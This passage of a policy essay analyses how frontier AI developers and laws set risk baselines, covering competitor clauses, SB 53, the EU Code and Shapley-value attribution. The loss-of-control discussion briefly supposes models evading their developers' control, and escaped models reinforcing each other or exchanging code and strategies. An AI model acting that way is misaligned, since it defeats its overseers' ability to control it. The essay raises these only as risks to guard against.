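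Under its February 2025 framework, Microsoft was to consider "the marginal capability uplift" from a model relative to other tools and information, including "currently available open-weights models". This baseline includes existing AI models and has no fixed date, so two Microsoft models with identical capabilities could receive different assessments if they came out six months apart.

Amazon's framework, published the same month, asked whether a model provides material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools". By 2025, "existing tools" could include chatbots. In the planning study by Gupta and colleagues, Amazon's researchers used a traditional search engine as the baseline, so that test followed the older, stricter meaning of the phrase.

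Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework applied the comparison with other models only to security against the theft of a model's weights. The company could adjust the security level if its model had no capabilities "meaningfully different" from those of publicly available models with weaker security. If a thief can get equivalent capabilities elsewhere, protecting the weights achieves less. However, "publicly available" may include models that people can use online but can't download, which their developers could still withdraw.

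### What competitor clauses permit

A competitor clause applies after a company has found its model dangerous enough to need strong safeguards. OpenAI's clause, the most detailed, covers cases where another developer releases, or merely develops, a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that this could raise the baseline risk in the world and limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of danger.

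Under its own conditions, OpenAI must judge that the change does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" and must publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

The condition about overall risk limits only the increase in risk. OpenAI compares the risk after it relaxes its safeguards with the risk if the rival's model exists and OpenAI's safeguards remain unchanged. The condition would allow a relaxation however high overall risk already was, provided the increase was not "meaningful". It sets no numerical threshold and relies on OpenAI's own judgement, so an outsider would need to know what OpenAI counts as a meaningful increase to check whether the company had complied.

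The requirement to remain more protective than the rival sets a minimum that depends on the rival's own safeguards. If the rival has almost none, OpenAI could remain "more protective" with very few. The clause has no provision for restoring the original safeguards if the rival later improves, and it does not require approval from outside the company.

Anthropic had a similar clause from October 2024 until it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The clause was broader in some respects. As quoted by Williams and colleagues, it applied when another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, so Anthropic could have used it before the rival's model existed. Anthropic justified the clause by arguing that relaxing its own safeguards would add only a small amount of risk. If it had used the clause, Anthropic would also have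 had to press for regulation in the United States to bring total risk down to an acceptable level, which OpenAI's clause does not require.

The current policy has no such clause, mainly because Anthropic no longer makes the promise that the clause qualified. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It explains that the previous policy promised to bring its models' "absolute risk levels" (own-systems risk) down to acceptable levels regardless of what others did. This makes the old promise sound firmer than it was, since the competitor clause already allowed an exception.

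Anthropic has replaced the exception with commitments that work in the opposite direction, requiring more of it depending on its competitors' capabilities and safeguards. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model capable of crossing the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic comes to believe that it no longer has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, again delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a manageable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

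Anthropic's policy change reverses the effect of missing evidence about competitors. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic's safeguards stayed in place unless it concluded that a competitor was doing worse. Under the current policy, its commitments to delay apply only if it has strong evidence that competitors are far behind or are safe. That evidence will often be unavailable because companies keep much of this information secret. The commitments also do not cover a close race with a careless rival, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

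Anthropic still allows itself to argue from marginal risk in its Risk Reports, under conditions that include acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. It defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems' risks are "relatively lower" given those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This definition covers only arguments that make the risk look smaller, although subtracting a baseline could in principle also show that a model adds a great deal of risk. The definition's scope also depends on the word "unavoidably", which fits the risks of a published open-weight model better than those of a rival's closed one.

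Google DeepMind removed a competitor clause, while some other companies added them. In February 2025 it wrote that adopting its protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It deleted that sentence in September but kept the narrower comparison for security.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to publish a transparency report for each model they release. A September 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach" focused on transparency.

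The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm from certain model behavior, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

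This definition is closest to own-systems risk, because a model can materially contribute to an attack that would have happened anyway. In the invented example, all 50 catastrophes in which attackers used the developer's model could count, depending on how much the model helped, rather than only the 20 that would not have happened without it. The law sets numbers for the harm but not for its probability, so a "foreseeable and material" risk could mean one in a hundred or one in a million.

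SB 53 contains one baseline. It excludes risk from information that a model provides if the public can get the information "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore compare a model's answers with a textbook or Wikipedia, as Bommasani and colleagues did in 2023, but it cannot use this exclusion to discount information that a rival's chatbot would also provide. On this point California's law is stricter than the competitor clauses, which allow a company to take rivals' models into account.

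The exclusion applies only to information, not to a model correcting a novice's failed experiment or carrying out an attack itself. Those forms of help may matter more as models become more capable. The exclusion also has no cutoff date, and it is unclear whether a website becomes a source "other than a foundation model" when someone posts a chatbot's answer on it.

SB 53 lets developers set their own capability thresholds, so their baselines can still differ. It also adds a legal definition of catastrophe alongside each company's own. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concerns thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under California's law but would fall far below OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain the company's compliance with the California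 and EU rules, acknowledges that the company's two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also uses separate compliance documents for statutory definitions.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar test of contribution. It covered serious harm "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's model if the harm included at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

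### The European Union

The EU's AI Act uses other models as a baseline in deciding which developers have the heaviest obligations. These fall on developers of models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This comparison of capabilities determines who must assess risk, but not how they must express the result.

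The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to comply with the Act. It calls for developers to estimate the absolute level of each systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The estimate covers both the probability and the severity of harm. Developers may give it as a range of percentages or in words such as "moderate", so the Code does not require a number.

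Its security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights the public can download. Protecting the weaker model from theft would do little good, because a thief could download the better one. The exemption is narrower than Google DeepMind's provision because the comparison model must be both open-weight and more capable. Whether the exemption applies is still debatable when the open model is better at most tasks but worse at a dangerous one.

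The Code has no equivalent exemption in its safety commitment, which covers measures such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Williams and colleagues found it unclear whether developers may take competitors into account under this commitment. The drafters wrote an exemption for security but did not repeat it for safety, which suggests that they did not intend a general exemption. But the Code does not expressly forbid developers from using a rival's model as the baseline for a risk estimate.

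The main baselines in these texts compare as follows. None of the provisions requires a numerical probability of catastrophe.

| Document and date | Baseline | Where it applies | Level or difference | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tools of 2021 | Choice of dangers; "High" threshold for weapons | Difference | How much help is "meaningful" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None | "Critical" threshold for hacking | Level of capability | How many systems are "many" |
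| OpenAI, April 2025 | World with a rival's less protected model | Competitor clause | Difference | What increase in overall risk is "meaningful" |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | World with only the best AI of 2023 | Threshold for novel weapons | Difference | Whether anything besides AI belongs to 2023 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Not stated | Industry recommendation for known weapons | Difference | What "more likely" is measured against |
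| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with weaker security | Security levels | Difference | What is "meaningfully different" |
| Meta, February 2025 | World without this particular model | "Critical" threshold | Difference | How to show that a model is unique |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Other tools, including current open-weight models | Capability assessment | Difference | Which date and which models |
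| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools | Capability assessment | Difference | Whether "tools" include AI |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Sources other than foundation models, for information only | Definition of catastrophic risk | Level, for one developer | What probability is "material" |
| EU Code, July 2025 | A more capable open-weight model | Exemption from security commitment | Difference | Which capabilities to compare |

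### Amodei's proposal for legislation

Debate over future legislation has so far focused more on when developers should assess risk than on the baseline they should use. Anthropic's chief executive outlined five principles for a law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The first would require companies to assess risk whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Stanton's summary mentions no baseline for these assessments.

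The second principle would let the government block a model that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public". This seems to limit the level of risk, which could mean the risk from one model or from the whole industry. A developer could still argue that a model no more dangerous than its rivals adds no unacceptable risk. The proposed speed limit could include a waiting period before developers use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future ones. This would compare models by capability, as the EU's definition does, and would not show how dangerous either model was.

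Amodei writes that Anthropic was founded on the idea that building AI carefully and influencing other developers would leave the world in less danger from AI than if nobody had started the company. This is a claim that the whole company has negative marginal risk, with a world without Anthropic as the baseline. A legal duty to assess each new model would not test this claim, because it covers effects that an assessment of a single model would miss, such as rivals copying Anthropic's safety methods or moving faster to compete with it.

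## Why developers' marginal risks do not add up to the total

Adding up developers' marginal risks does not reliably give the total risk. The sum could be zero, or twice the total, even if every frontier developer calculated its own figure correctly and all of them used the same definition of catastrophe, the same period and the same date.

For a whole developer, as opposed to a single model, marginal risk is the total risk with everyone present minus the total risk if that developer's models did not exist and all the others did. If R is the total risk from the developers in the brackets, that is:

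R(all developers) − R(all developers except this one)

The baseline is therefore a post-AI one that includes every rival. People often use the same subtraction to measure how much good someone does. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argued that it gives paradoxical answers when several people contribute to one result, and the same is true of harm. To keep the arithmetic simple, the invented examples below assume that only the developers' models can cause a catastrophe, so the risk without any of them is zero.

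### Independent risks, substitutes and complements

Adding up developers' marginal risks gives roughly the total when the risks are small and independent. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance per year of losing control of a model and causing a catastrophe, whatever happens at the other four. The chance that all five avoid it is 0.99 to the fifth power, or 95.10%, so total risk is 4.90%. With only four developers it would be 3.94%. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore 0.96 percentage points, and the five marginal risks add up to 4.80 points.

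The missing 0.10 points come from years in which two or more developers fail. Removing one of them would not prevent a catastrophe in such a year, so the year is not counted in any developer's marginal risk. The gap is small when each developer's risk is 1%, but it becomes large as the risks grow. If each developer had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total would be 67.2% and each marginal risk 8.2 points. At 50% each, the total would rise to 96.9%, but each marginal risk would fall to 3.1 points. Each developer could then report a smaller marginal risk despite being more dangerous, because the others would probably cause a catastrophe anyway.

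When models are perfect substitutes, developers' marginal risks can add up to zero even though the total risk is not zero. Suppose an attacker needs any one of five equivalent models, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 5% if at least one is available and zero otherwise. If one developer withdrew its model, attackers would switch to another and the risk would still be 5%. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore zero, and so is the sum. The risk would remain 5% even if four developers withdrew their models, and would fall to zero only if all five did.

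Courts have long faced the same difficulty. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) describes two campers who each carelessly leave a fire burning in a dry forest. The fires merge and destroy a hunting lodge, though either fire alone would have destroyed it. Under the standard legal test, a defendant is responsible only if the harm would not have happened without their act. Applied strictly, this test excuses both campers. Williams and colleagues give a similar example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. No single mine could have saved the worker by taking precautions, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

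Real models are imperfect substitutes, since some attackers won't know about the alternatives or won't manage to switch. If attackers were spread evenly across the five models and one in ten would give up if they lost access to their usual model, each developer's marginal risk would be about 0.1 points. The sum would be 0.5 points, a tenth of the total. For other harms, the sum of marginal risks is closer to the total. Williams and colleagues expect accidents such as harmful medical advice to become more common as more people use poorly safeguarded models.

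When models are complements, meaning that an attack needs all of them, the developers' marginal risks add up to more than the total risk. Suppose an attack requires two models from different developers, and the yearly risk is 2% with both available and zero with only one. Removing either model removes the whole 2%, so each developer has a marginal risk of 2 percentage points and the sum is 4 points, double the total. If the attack required three models, each from a different developer, the sum would be triple the total. Such combinations are a practical concern, because *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that attackers can misuse models together even when each is safe on its own. In these examples, a developer that tested its model against a pre-AI baseline, with no other model available to the attacker, would find no added risk.

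Sometimes the sum matches the total by accident. In another case from Ferey and Dehez, three firms pour a chemical into a salmon pond, where it takes 75 units to kill the fish. One firm pours in 50 units and the others 30 each. Without the largest polluter the fish would have lived, but without just one of the smaller ones they would still have died. The largest polluter's marginal contribution is therefore the entire loss and the other two firms' contributions are zero, so the sum equals the total loss. Yet the largest polluter's 50 units would not have killed the fish without the chemical from at least one of the other firms.

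### Attributable fractions in epidemiology

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they divide disease among its causes. An attributable fraction is the share of cases that would not have occurred without a given exposure, such as smoking. It corresponds to marginal risk divided by total risk.

*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) uses hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer to explain why these fractions overlap. Each year, per 100,000 people, there is 1 case among people who neither smoke nor drink, 4 among those who only smoke, 3 among those who only drink, and 12 among those who do both. If the people who do both had never smoked, they would have had 3 cases instead of 12, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases. If they had never drunk alcohol, they would have had 4, so alcohol accounts for 67%. The two fractions add up to 142%.

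Of the 12 cases, 1 would have happened anyway, 3 were due to smoking alone, 2 were due to alcohol alone, and 6 required both. Those 6 are counted twice, once towards smoking and once towards alcohol. Rothman and Greenland note that because a case can have many necessary causes, the sum of attributable fractions has no upper limit.

In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work caused as much as 40% of cancer. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that far less than 40% remained. The 40% may have been too high, but the objection was wrong, because the same case of cancer can be due to both smoking and asbestos and so count toward both percentages. A developer would make the same mistake if it argued that its rivals' models accounted for 90% of total risk and that its own share could therefore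 be at most 10%.

The overlap also appears in real data. A global disease burden study attributed 39.1% of deaths from oesophageal cancer to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, 19.0% to a diet low in fruit, 18.6% to high body mass and 7.3% to chewing tobacco. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (Lee and Wu, 2023) points out that these shares total 115.8%, which leaves no room for any other cause. Lee and Wu divided the deaths again so that each counted only once. The five factors acting separately accounted for about 42%, combinations of them for about 33%, and everything else for about 25%. These figures depend on six assumptions, including that the exposures occur independently of one another, and Lee and Wu acknowledge that all six are difficult to check.

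### Three developers in a race

Substitution also affects scenarios in which AI systems themselves cause the catastrophe. According to an online essay opposing the use of marginal risk, one developer's marginal risk should be roughly a third to a tenth of the total if there are three to ten frontier developers. A reader replied with an example in which the fraction is much smaller.

In the example, three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. All three are equally likely to build one first, and the first system decides the outcome. There is a 10% chance that its developer has aligned it well enough that it spares humanity and stops more dangerous systems from appearing later, and a 90% chance that everyone dies.

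The chance that none of the three developers builds such a system is 0.2 cubed, or 0.8%. The chance that someone builds one is therefore 99.2%, and nine times out of ten it is fatal, so the total risk is 89.28%. With two developers, the chance that someone builds one is 96% and the total risk is 86.4%, so the third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points. Because the three are identical, each has the same marginal risk, and the three marginal risks sum to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total. The essayist accepted the correction and added that simple division is more accurate when the risks are smaller. In the example with five independent developers, each one's marginal risk was close to a fifth of the total.

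The probabilities are illustrative, but they show that a developer's marginal risk can be much smaller than the risk from its own systems. Each developer has a marginal risk of 2.88 points, but its own-systems risk, the chance that it builds the system that kills everyone, is about ten times as high, at 29.76%. The three own-systems risks add up to the total of 89.28% because only one developer's system is responsible in each catastrophe. They would not add up to the total if catastrophes involved several developers' systems. In the attack that needed two models, each developer has an own-systems risk of 2%, and the sum is again double the total.

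Marginal risk is also a poor measure of how much good a developer could do by being more careful. If one of the three raised its chance of success at alignment from 10% to 20%, total risk would fall by 3.3 points, more than if it left the race. A developer with a 90% chance of success would reduce total risk from 86.4%, with only its two rivals racing, to 62.8%. Its marginal risk would be about −23.6 points, which is the kind of effect that Amodei hopes Anthropic has. This calculation assumes that the developer's entry doesn't change how its rivals behave.

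### Shared technology and competition

Developers use similar methods to train their models, so one company's failure may be a sign that others will fail too. Suppose the 1% yearly risk from each of the five developers comes entirely from a shared source. Each year there is a 2% chance that a dangerous flaw emerges in the methods they all use, and if it does, each developer has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. Anyone assessing a single company would still estimate its yearly risk at 1%.

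The total risk, however, drops from 4.90% to 1.94%, because the failures now cluster in a few bad years. Each developer's marginal risk drops proportionally much more, from 0.96 points to 0.06, because in a bad year the other four will probably cause a catastrophe without it. The five marginal risks add up to 0.31 points, less than a sixth of the total.

Clustering is worse when a catastrophe requires several failures at once. If at least two of the five developers had to fail in the same year, total risk would be about 0.1% with independent failures and 1.6% with the shared flaw. Bank regulators worry about the same problem. *The systemic importance of financial institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2009) modelled 20 banks, each with a 0.1% chance of default. When half of the banks became much more dependent on economic conditions that affected all 20, the expected loss in a severe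 crisis rose from 4.0% to 6.8% of the size of the banking system. Each bank's chance of default stayed the same, so a supervisor who checked only those chances would have missed the increase.

An additional developer can also change what the others do. In the three-developer race, suppose the third company's arrival makes everyone rush, cutting each developer's chance of aligning its system from 10% to 5%. Total risk becomes 94.24%, and the third company's marginal risk is 7.84 percentage points instead of 2.88. Most of that increase comes from its effect on the other companies, so testing its own models would not reveal it. More developers may also make an agreement to slow down harder to reach and increase the chance that someone breaks it.

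Competitor clauses formally allow for this effect. Williams and colleagues warn that if one company weakens its safeguards, others could quickly do the same to avoid a competitive disadvantage. The first company may have estimated its marginal risk by assuming that its rivals' safeguards would stay the same.

### Averaging over the order of entry

The increments do add up to the total if developers are counted in the order they arrive. In the race, the first developer raises total risk from zero to 72%, the second adds 14.4 points and the third adds 2.88. These add up to 89.28% because each increment starts from the level the last one reached. But the three developers are identical, and the first one's figure is 25 times the third's only because it started earlier.

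The first developer's marginal risk would also fall from 72 points to 14.4 and then to 2.88 if it recalculated after each rival arrived, even though it was as dangerous as ever and total risk had risen. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) describes the same pattern for disease. When researchers calculate the effect of removing several risk factors one after another, the order changes the figure for each factor but not the sum.

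The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, deals with this by averaging over every possible order. It gives each participant what Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, called the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For a developer's share of total risk, that means calculating the following for each order of entry and taking the average:

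R(earlier entrants and this developer) − R(earlier entrants)

In the race, each developer comes first in a third of the orders, second in a third and last in a third. Its share is the average of 72, 14.4 and 2.88, or 29.76 points, and the three shares add up to the total. The same method gives these results for the other examples:

| Example | Total risk | Marginal risk of each developer | Sum of marginal risks | Shapley share of each developer |
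|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent risks of 1% | 4.90% | 0.96 points | 4.80 points | 0.98 points |
| Five equivalent models | 5% | 0 | 0 | 1 point |
| Two models that an attacker must combine | 2% | 2 points | 4 points | 1 point |
| Race between three developers | 89.28% | 2.88 points | 8.64 points | 29.76 points |

The method is more useful when the participants differ, since it divides the total equally among identical ones. In the salmon pond, the largest polluter, which poured in 50 units, pushes the chemical past the lethal level in four of the six possible orders, and each of the other firms does so in one. The largest polluter is therefore assigned two thirds of the loss, and the others a sixth each. Tarashev and colleagues recommend the method for dividing the risk of a financial crisis among banks. They note that the shares always add up exactly to the total, identical participants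 get identical shares, and a participant who adds nothing to any group gets zero.

### The limits of a fair share

The Shapley value requires far more information than marginal risk because it requires an estimate of the total risk for every possible group of developers. Three developers can form 7 groups, five can form 31, and ten can form 1,023. Ferey and Dehez note that all of these groups are hypothetical except the one that includes every developer.

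Researchers in other fields can use data to estimate risk for the hypothetical groups. Ferguson and colleagues studied ten risk factors for stroke using records of patients and healthy people from 32 countries. The ten factors can be removed in more than 3.6 million orders, so the researchers sampled orders at random and suggested that about 1,000 were enough. Sampling would save an AI analyst computing time too, but the analyst would still have no data on hypothetical groups, such as a world in which only the third and seventh largest developers exist.

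The shares also depend on who counts as a separate participant. If two companies offer equivalent models and the total risk is 5%, each has a share of 2.5 percentage points. If one of them splits into two firms that both offer the model, each of the three firms has a share of 1.67 points. The two new firms together account for two thirds of the risk, and their rival's share has fallen by a third, although attackers have the same capabilities as before.

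Even a perfectly calculated share does not predict what would happen if a developer stopped. If a government closed one of the three companies in the race, total risk would fall by only 2.88 points, although that company's share is 29.76 points. If it closed one of the two companies whose models attackers must combine, total risk would fall by 2 points, twice that company's share. Marginal risk is the right measure of the effect of closing one company while the others carry on. To predict the effect of closing two, the government would need to compare total risk with and without both, because adding their separate marginal risks could give the wrong answer.

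Rothman and Greenland would object to dividing some harms among their causes. They describe a breed of chicken that develops yellow legs only if it has certain genes and eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds will think the trait is genetic, while one who keeps only the susceptible breed and varies the feed will attribute it to diet. Both causes are necessary, and Rothman and Greenland see "no reasonable way" to assign a portion to each. The Shapley value would assign half to each, but that split follows from a rule about treating participants equally, and no experiment could confirm it.

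A rule of this kind makes more sense when people have to divide a bill. Ferey and Dehez propose the Shapley value as a benchmark for sharing compensation among several wrongdoers, and stress that someone whose act was unnecessary for the harm may still have contributed to it. Their companion paper, *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), shows that a weighted version matches an American legal procedure that divides damages first by causation and then by responsibility. The weights let a court charge a reckless party more than a careful one, so the shares partly reflect a judgement about blame.

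A cause's fair share of a harm can be well below the effect of removing that cause. Lee and Wu attribute 19.7% of oral cancer deaths among men in Taiwan to smoking alone, 18.5% to chewing betel quid alone, 27.1% to the two habits acting together and the rest to other causes. The Shapley value would split the joint part equally and assign about 32% of the deaths to betel quid. But if all the men stopped chewing betel quid and their smoking did not change, deaths would fall by 45.6%, because the deaths that required both habits would also be prevented.

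## How total risk can grow while every reported increase is small

Marginal risks add up to the change in total risk (the yearly probability of a catastrophe from all sources) when each developer starts from the level the previous release left, as in the three-developer race. A series of small, accurate figures can therefore add up to a large rise in total risk that no developer reports.

### Six releases under the limit

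Suppose total risk is 1.0% a year, and every developer has agreed not to release a model that adds more than 0.25 percentage points. Developers then release six models that add 0.2 points each. Each developer's baseline is the world just before its own release.

| Release | Risk just before | Risk just after | Reported increase | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
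| 2 | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 3 | 1.4% | 1.6% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 4 | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 6 | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.2 points | 1.2 points |

All six models meet the limit, but together they add nearly five times as much risk as the limit allows for a single model. The expected frequency of a catastrophe rises from about once in 100 years to about once every 45 years.

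If R0 is the risk at the start and R1 to R6 are the levels after each release, the reported increases add up as follows:

(R1 − R0) + (R2 − R1) + … + (R6 − R5) = R6 − R0

The levels in between cancel out, because each one appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This works for any number of releases of any size, as long as nothing else affects the risk between them. If laboratory equipment became cheaper after the third release, the extra risk would already be in the fourth developer's baseline, so none of the six reported increases would include it.

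With a fixed baseline, the problem would show up at the second release, when the increase over the original 1.0% reaches 0.4 percentage points and exceeds the limit.

Reporting each increase as a percentage of the previous release's risk would make the growth look even smaller. The first release raises the risk by 20% and the sixth by only 10%, so the increases appear to shrink even though they are all the same size. A percentage limit on each increase would also allow faster growth. Six releases that each raised the risk by 20% would take it from 1.0% to 3.0%.

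If each new model raises risk by the same percentage, total risk grows exponentially. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk". The paper accepts that comparing a new model with those already available can help show what its release would add. But it objects to making an open-weight release depend on a comparison with the previous open-weight release, which it calls a slippery slope.

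Even the sum of the reports will be too small if developers include their rivals' expected releases in the baseline. Suppose that two companies prepare equivalent models at each of the six steps. The first to be released would add 0.2 points, and the second would add nothing. If each company assumes that its rival will release anyway, both will report an increase of zero. After six rounds, the twelve reports add up to zero, although total risk has risen to 2.2%. For models that attackers have to combine, the same practice would overstate the rise.

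*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* warned that counting expected releases could make every company reckless. Anthropic's former competitor clause did not rule out counting them.

### Smaller steps and more companies

A limit on each increase does not limit total risk, because developers can keep adding permitted increases indefinitely. It also does not limit how fast the risk grows, because that depends on how often they release models as well. In the example, total risk rises by 0.2 points a year with one release a year, and by 2.4 points a year with one release a month.

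A developer can also get around the limit by splitting a large increase into smaller ones. A model that added 0.6 points would be unacceptable, but three successive versions that added 0.2 points each would all pass, even though the final model and the total risk would be the same. The online essay opposing marginal risk makes this objection and suggests that a limit on the rate of increase would make more sense, although its author had not seen anyone propose one.

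According to the essay, the increases also compound across developers. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. After a year at that pace, the risk would be 3.3 times its original level, although each company's own releases would have raised it by only about 13%. A limit on each company's rate would therefore have to become stricter as more companies entered the market.

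Limiting total risk would solve these problems but create another. With a maximum of 2.0% a year, only the first five releases in the example could go ahead, even though the sixth model is no more dangerous than the first. The developers would need a way to decide who gets the remaining allowance.

Fixed capability thresholds offer partial protection against risk that grows in small steps. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological and chemical weapons to what the tools of 2021 provided, so a series of minor updates should eventually cross its "High" threshold, however small each one is. But this protection depends on testing the updates. OpenAI's framework covers incremental updates if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", and a model derived from one below the threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures. Several small updates could therefore add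 up to a significant change before anyone repeats the full tests.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls for developers to retest models after any material change to the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. But it bases the intensity of testing on how a model compares with the most capable closed models. As those closed models improve, a model with a given level of capability will qualify for lighter testing, even if it is as dangerous as before.

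### Three judgments behind a competitor clause

Total risk can grow through weaker safeguards as well as new capabilities. Competitor clauses allow companies to weaken the safeguards on models they already know to be dangerous. In their October 2025 brief on these clauses, Williams and colleagues identify three things a company has to judge before relaxing its safeguards: whether the rival's model has reached a dangerous level of capability, whether the rival's safeguards are really weaker, and whether relaxing its own would leave total risk roughly unchanged.

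Judging a rival's capability is hard, since companies have trouble classifying even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without having established that the model needed them. It explained that evaluating capabilities is "inherently challenging" and takes longer as models approach a threshold. A company that overestimates a rival may relax its safeguards in response, making its own model the first dangerous one without strong protection.

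The rival's safeguards are no easier to judge. Some operate before the model's release, so testing the released model may not reveal them. Two companies can also achieve equivalent protection with different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that companies appear to lack rigorous methods for evaluating their own safeguards, so they are unlikely to be able to compare them reliably with a rival's.

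A company that overestimates a rival's capability or underestimates its safeguards will weaken its own protections, and commercial pressure encourages both mistakes. The opposite mistakes only lead the company to keep protections that it could have relaxed. Williams and colleagues also expect bias to make companies overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors'. Even without bias, a company that had an independent 80% chance of getting each of the three judgments right would get all three right only about half the time.

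The judgment about total risk depends on the kind of danger. Williams and colleagues give three conditions under which the risk of misuse would stay the same if a company lowered its safeguards to the level of an equally capable rival's. Attackers would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and think attackers would probably gain something from using both models.

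Suppose 100 people want help with an attack. One company's unprotected model could provide it, but only 60 of them know about that model and manage to use it. The other 40 try only a better-known company's model, whose safeguards stop them. If the better-known company lowers its safeguards to its rival's level, all 100 can get help, two thirds more than before, although no new capability has appeared. The original 60 may benefit too, because they can now combine the two models.

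In the same example, a competitor clause would do little harm if 98 of the 100 were already using the rival's model and the second model offered them nothing extra. Relaxing the safeguards would then help only two more people. This is most plausible when the rival's model is famous, free and easy to run. A company relying on this argument would need evidence about how attackers choose their tools, not just a comparison of test scores.

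### Accidents and loss of control

The argument that attackers will use another model does not apply to accidents, because nobody is choosing a tool in order to cause harm. Suppose a poorly protected chatbot gives one user in a million fatal medical advice each year. A company with 10 million users would cause 10 deaths a year. If a competitor with 90 million users then adopted equally weak protections, it would cause another 90. Most of the competitor's users would never have used the first company's chatbot, so they would not have received fatal advice from it.

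Williams and colleagues also count psychosis linked to chatbot use and assistance with suicide among the accident risks that grow with the number of users. These cases are a weaker objection to OpenAI's clause than to competitor baselines in general, because the clause applies only to the framework's main categories of severe danger, which exclude most medical accidents. The link between use and risk matters more for the clause when an accident could be catastrophic.

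Loss of control is one such accident. If a poorly protected model had a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a catastrophe on each task, ten billion tasks a year would produce a yearly risk of about 1%. A second company running a similar model for another ten billion tasks would bring the total to about 2%, because the risk from the first company's model doesn't make the second company's tasks any safer.

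Williams and colleagues similarly calculate that two models, each with a 1% chance of loss of control, could carry double the risk of one. This assumes that the failures are largely independent. If both models failed because of the same hidden flaw, the second would add less risk, as in the earlier example of shared technology. Williams and colleagues also suggest that the second could add more, because escaped models might reinforce each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies. They don't estimate how likely this is, so the claim that risk would more than double is speculative. The more modest claim that a second poorly controlled system usually adds some risk holds as long as the two don't always fail together.

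### Sudden and gradual erosion

Even if companies made all three judgments correctly, competitor clauses could erode safety standards across the industry. Williams and colleagues distinguish a race to the bottom from a "boiling frog" dynamic.

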